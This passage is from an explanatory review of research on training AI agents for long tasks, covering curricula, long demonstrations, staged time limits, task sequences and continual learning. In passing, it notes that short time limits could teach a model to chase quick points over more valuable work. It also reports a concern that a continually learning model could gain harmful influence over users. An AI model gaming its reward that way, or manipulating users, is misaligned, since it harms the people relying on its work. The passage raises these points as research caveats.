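The expected figures are powers of 82.8%, the model's initial accuracy on single problems. Its actual accuracy on chains was far lower, and Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require other skills too, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Chaining can also put unusual numbers into a problem, which may explain part of the gap. Training only on single problems raised accuracy on two-problem chains to just 39.4% and did not help with longer ones. Training only on five-problem chains also failed, because the model almost never earned a reward.

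However, each stage of the gradual training improved accuracy on chains longer than any the model had trained on. After training on up to three problems, its accuracy on four-problem chains rose from 6.7% to 15.6%. The gradual training also improved accuracy on harder mathematics tests, by a factor of up to 2.06. In this experiment, short chains taught some of the skill that isolated steps were too short to teach, though even the longest chain was far shorter than an agent's episode.

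### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the running-total task, accuracy fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was in turn 100. This also happened in models with more than 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct. In this effect, which they call self-conditioning, each mistake makes the next more likely, so long tasks are harder than a constant error rate would suggest.

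Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or that removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the context may help. Removing earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning. Both findings favour training on short episodes, since a model can learn to reason on short problems and a harness can remove old text.

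A harness can't safely discard work that the model still needs, though. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long series of data-analysis requests, found that they took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, and warns that less checking may leave early errors undetected. Resetting the working environment once during the task helped when the agent had been getting less than 30% of the later requests right, and hurt when it had been getting more than 70% right. Part of this pattern may be chance, because tasks selected for a low score tend to score higher on any second attempt. Even if the effect is real, the harness would need a way to check whether the accumulated work is sound before resetting the environment.

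### Behaviour that short tasks may not teach

Some decisions arise mainly in long work, such as how much to keep after discovering an old mistake, or when to stop. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* found that the length of the demonstrations a model imitates affects when it stops. Models trained on short beginnings stopped too soon, while those trained on long stretches continued too long. Training with a limit of 12,000 tokens led to more solved Terminal-Bench tasks than training with a limit of 16,000. Results improved when models trained first on short beginnings and then only on the continuations to which they already assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this increased the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126.

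Working from summaries may also need practice at length, since Li and colleagues found that models trained without compaction adapted to it unevenly.

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that a model stopped too early on PaperBench, a test that requires reproducing the experiments in a research paper and can take more than 12 hours. The model, which had 106 billion weights and was fine-tuned on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and search, worked for only 1.5 hours and 115 turns on average. After it was also trained to imitate long demonstrations, it worked for 8.9 hours and 733 turns, and its score rose from 38.6 to 55.9.

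### Imitating long demonstrations

That improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Every chosen token in a demonstration is a target, so no final reward has to be divided among the actions. This method requires a teacher model that can already do the work, in this case Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Many demonstrations were too long for the student's context window, so Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces. Every piece starts with the task and the part in which the teacher reads the paper. Suppose the window holds 100,000 tokens, the demonstration has 400,000 and this opening takes up 20,000. Each piece then has room for another 80,000 tokens. If neighbouring pieces share 20,000 of these, six pieces cover the whole demonstration. Later pieces leave out the history between the opening and their own part of the demonstration, whereas compaction would summarise it.

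*QUEST* (2026) also splits long records, which let it train research agents on records of over 200,000 tokens with only 16 H100 processors. It claims that the resulting agents can extrapolate to research sessions of any length, but splitting the records doesn't guarantee this.

Long demonstrations are useful only if the work in them needs the length. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, had one agent build each task and another attempt it. The builder revised the task if the second agent could skip the main work, for instance because the files already contained the function it was supposed to write. The system then added requirements that depended on earlier results.

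The 2,852 demonstrations averaged 52.8 turns, compared with 4 to 16 in nine other collections. Supervised fine-tuning on them improved Qwen3.5-27B by 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This gain is relative to the original Qwen model, so it doesn't show how much the length of the demonstrations contributed. In case studies with a 12-hour budget, the fine-tuned model kept experimenting after finding a first solution.

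*AREX-2* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, trains a model on demonstrations of repeated improvement. A teacher agent works for hours on a machine-learning or programming task, submits a solution, sees its score and tries again. The total improvement is roughly the number of rounds that raise the score times the average gain in those rounds, so a model has to learn both to find improvements and to keep finding them.

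The training data include attempts that ended well, even if many of their experiments failed. The student is trained to produce only the steps that make progress, such as diagnosing a failure or changing the approach. The failures stay in the context, so the student learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

The resulting model, which has 27 billion weights, won a medal in 81.8% of the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench Lite, with up to 12 hours per task and documents of useful advice in its context. It also did better at web research than two earlier AREX models, although the researchers had added no new research demonstrations. They see this as evidence that the ability to keep improving a solution transfers between fields. But the earlier models had 4 and 122 billion weights, so both the underlying model and the data changed, and either or both could explain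 the improvement.

### Raising the time limit in stages

Lambert thought carefully chosen demonstrations would help, but was unsure whether they would prepare a model for extensive reinforcement learning. KLong provides some evidence that they can. After the imitation phase, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours, then four, then six. When time ran out, another model scored the unfinished code against a rubric.

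| Stage | Type of training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | Supervised | 38.6 |
| Long demonstrations, split | Supervised | 55.9 |
| Two-hour limit | Reinforcement learning | 57.3 |
| Four-hour limit | Reinforcement learning | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | Reinforcement learning | 62.6 |

Imitation added 17.3 of the 24 points gained, and reinforcement learning added the other 6.7. The reinforcement learning episodes were shorter than a full attempt, so its gain supports training on moderately shortened episodes. Scores rose with longer time limits, but the six-hour model had also trained for longer in total, so the longer limits may not have caused the rise. A two-hour limit could also teach the model to choose work that earns points quickly over a slow experiment that would earn more later.

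The reinforcement learning helped only slightly on other benchmarks. It raised the number of solved tasks from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a hard version of Terminal-Bench, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a security test.

### Starting near the end

A reverse curriculum shortens episodes by starting the model near the end of a successful attempt, then moving the starting point earlier as the model becomes reliable. In the double-charge repair, the model might start at turn 290 of a successful episode, when it only has to fix the last failing test, then at turn 280, and so on.

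*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a way to divide credit at each starting point between the first few actions and the continuation that follows. The model makes eight attempts at these actions. The program groups attempts with the same actions and runs two continuations from each resulting state. Suppose the starting point is just before the diagnosis in turn 40. The model chooses the retry queue in six attempts, and both continuations fail. It chooses the payment records in the other two, and one of the two continuations succeeds. The estimated success rates are 0 and 0.5, and their average over the eight attempts is 0.125. Subtracting that average gives an advantage of −0.125 for choosing the queue and +0.375 for choosing the payment records. The program compares the continuations from the payment records only with each other, so the successful one gets +1 and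 the failed one −1.

The reverse stage keeps the model close to the known solution, so once the model can solve most tasks from the beginning, a forward stage trains it on situations it reaches by itself. On WebShop, eight attempts led to 2.2 different states on average late in the reverse stage and 4.9 late in the forward stage. With the smaller of two models, the reverse stage alone gave a success rate of 68.8%, adding the forward stage raised it to 74.7%, and dividing the credit in both stages raised it to 80.2%.

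With a 7-billion-weight model, the full method scored 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop, compared with 90.8% and 72.8% for GiGPO. Du and colleagues took the GiGPO results from the earlier paper. The variation they report for their own method comes from retesting one trained model, not from repeating the training. Their episodes were also short, at most 50 turns.

The method requires a way to restore intermediate states and a successful attempt to start from, which may not exist for the hardest long tasks. If the starting point moves back evenly from the end of a 300-turn repair to its beginning, the average remaining work is about 150 turns, which halves the average compute per attempt. But once the starting point reaches the beginning, the model has to train on full-length episodes.

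### Where an episode ends

In practice, an agent may do one task after another with the same files and notes. Froger and colleagues studied this in *No Reset*, a late-2026 paper. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that they joined tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences in which conversation, files and earlier mistakes carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks were less reliable on these sequences. Reinforcement learning on sequences, which they call Seq-RL, made agents more reliable and also helped with kinds of tasks they hadn't been trained on. Voss gives no scores, and *No Reset* was still under review, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

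*CRONOS* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment in which robots performed four tasks in a row. Models trained with and without a reset between tasks did about equally well on the first task. On the second, training without resets raised one model's success rate from 26% to 40% and another's from 18% to 33%. On the fourth, it nearly doubled the first model's success rate and tripled the second's. This is evidence against relying only on separate short tasks, because a model trained that way never has to start from the state its previous task left behind.

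Whether such a sequence is one episode depends on which actions each reward affects. Suppose a model makes five repairs in the same repository. During the second, it writes a note about which settings file is in use, and the fifth repair later succeeds because of that note. If each reward affects only the actions within its own repair, writing the note gets no credit for the fifth repair. If rewards also affect actions in earlier repairs, writing the note does get credit, and the sequence is in effect one long episode with five rewards. But every irrelevant action in the second repair then gets credit too, which brings back the noise of long episodes.

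An episode in this sense continues even when the context is cleared. In one environment from *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an agent makes a series of related purchases over six sessions. The environment deletes the conversation after each session, so the agent must save the customer's requirements and earlier decisions in files. *Mosaic* (2026) warns that training over several sessions can increase policy lag and make episodes in a group harder to compare. In the five repairs, for example, 16 attempts would start the fifth repair with 16 different versions of the code.

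*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared research agents that kept their state between tasks with agents that started afresh. All five agents made faster progress on average with persistent state, mainly because they found a first valid solution sooner, but their final results were not consistently better.

### Continual learning

None of these arrangements requires developers to keep updating a model's weights after release. Lambert uses the term continual learning for regularly updating a model based on its use, instead of serving fixed weights after training.

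| Arrangement | What carries over | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| One very long episode | Context, summaries and files, until the final reward | During training |
| A fixed model in a persistent session | Files and notes from earlier tasks | Not during use |
| Training on task sequences | State from earlier tasks in the sequence | During training |
| Continual learning | The weights, and possibly files and notes as well | During use |

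Some training systems load new weights in the middle of an episode, but this happens during training, and the developer can freeze the model afterwards. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) makes a similar distinction in robotics. Its robots train with few resets but are still evaluated on ordinary episodes, and the paper distinguishes this from lifelong learning.

The length of an episode doesn't determine whether a model learns continually. *Artificial Id* (2026) contrasts an agent that pursues one objective for days and then stops with one that carries its state into later activities. The second agent could still have fixed weights. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a stricter standard, in which the agent has a single lifetime and the evaluator never returns it to a prepared starting state.

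Very long episodes and continual learning share the practical problem that many real projects happen only once and have no clear score. Lambert expects that solving continual learning would take an unpredictable scientific breakthrough. He also has reservations about the goal, because a company's model that learned rapidly from private conversations could gain harmful influence over its users. He prefers letting a model refer to past conversations and corrections, which can keep it from repeating a mistake without changing its weights.
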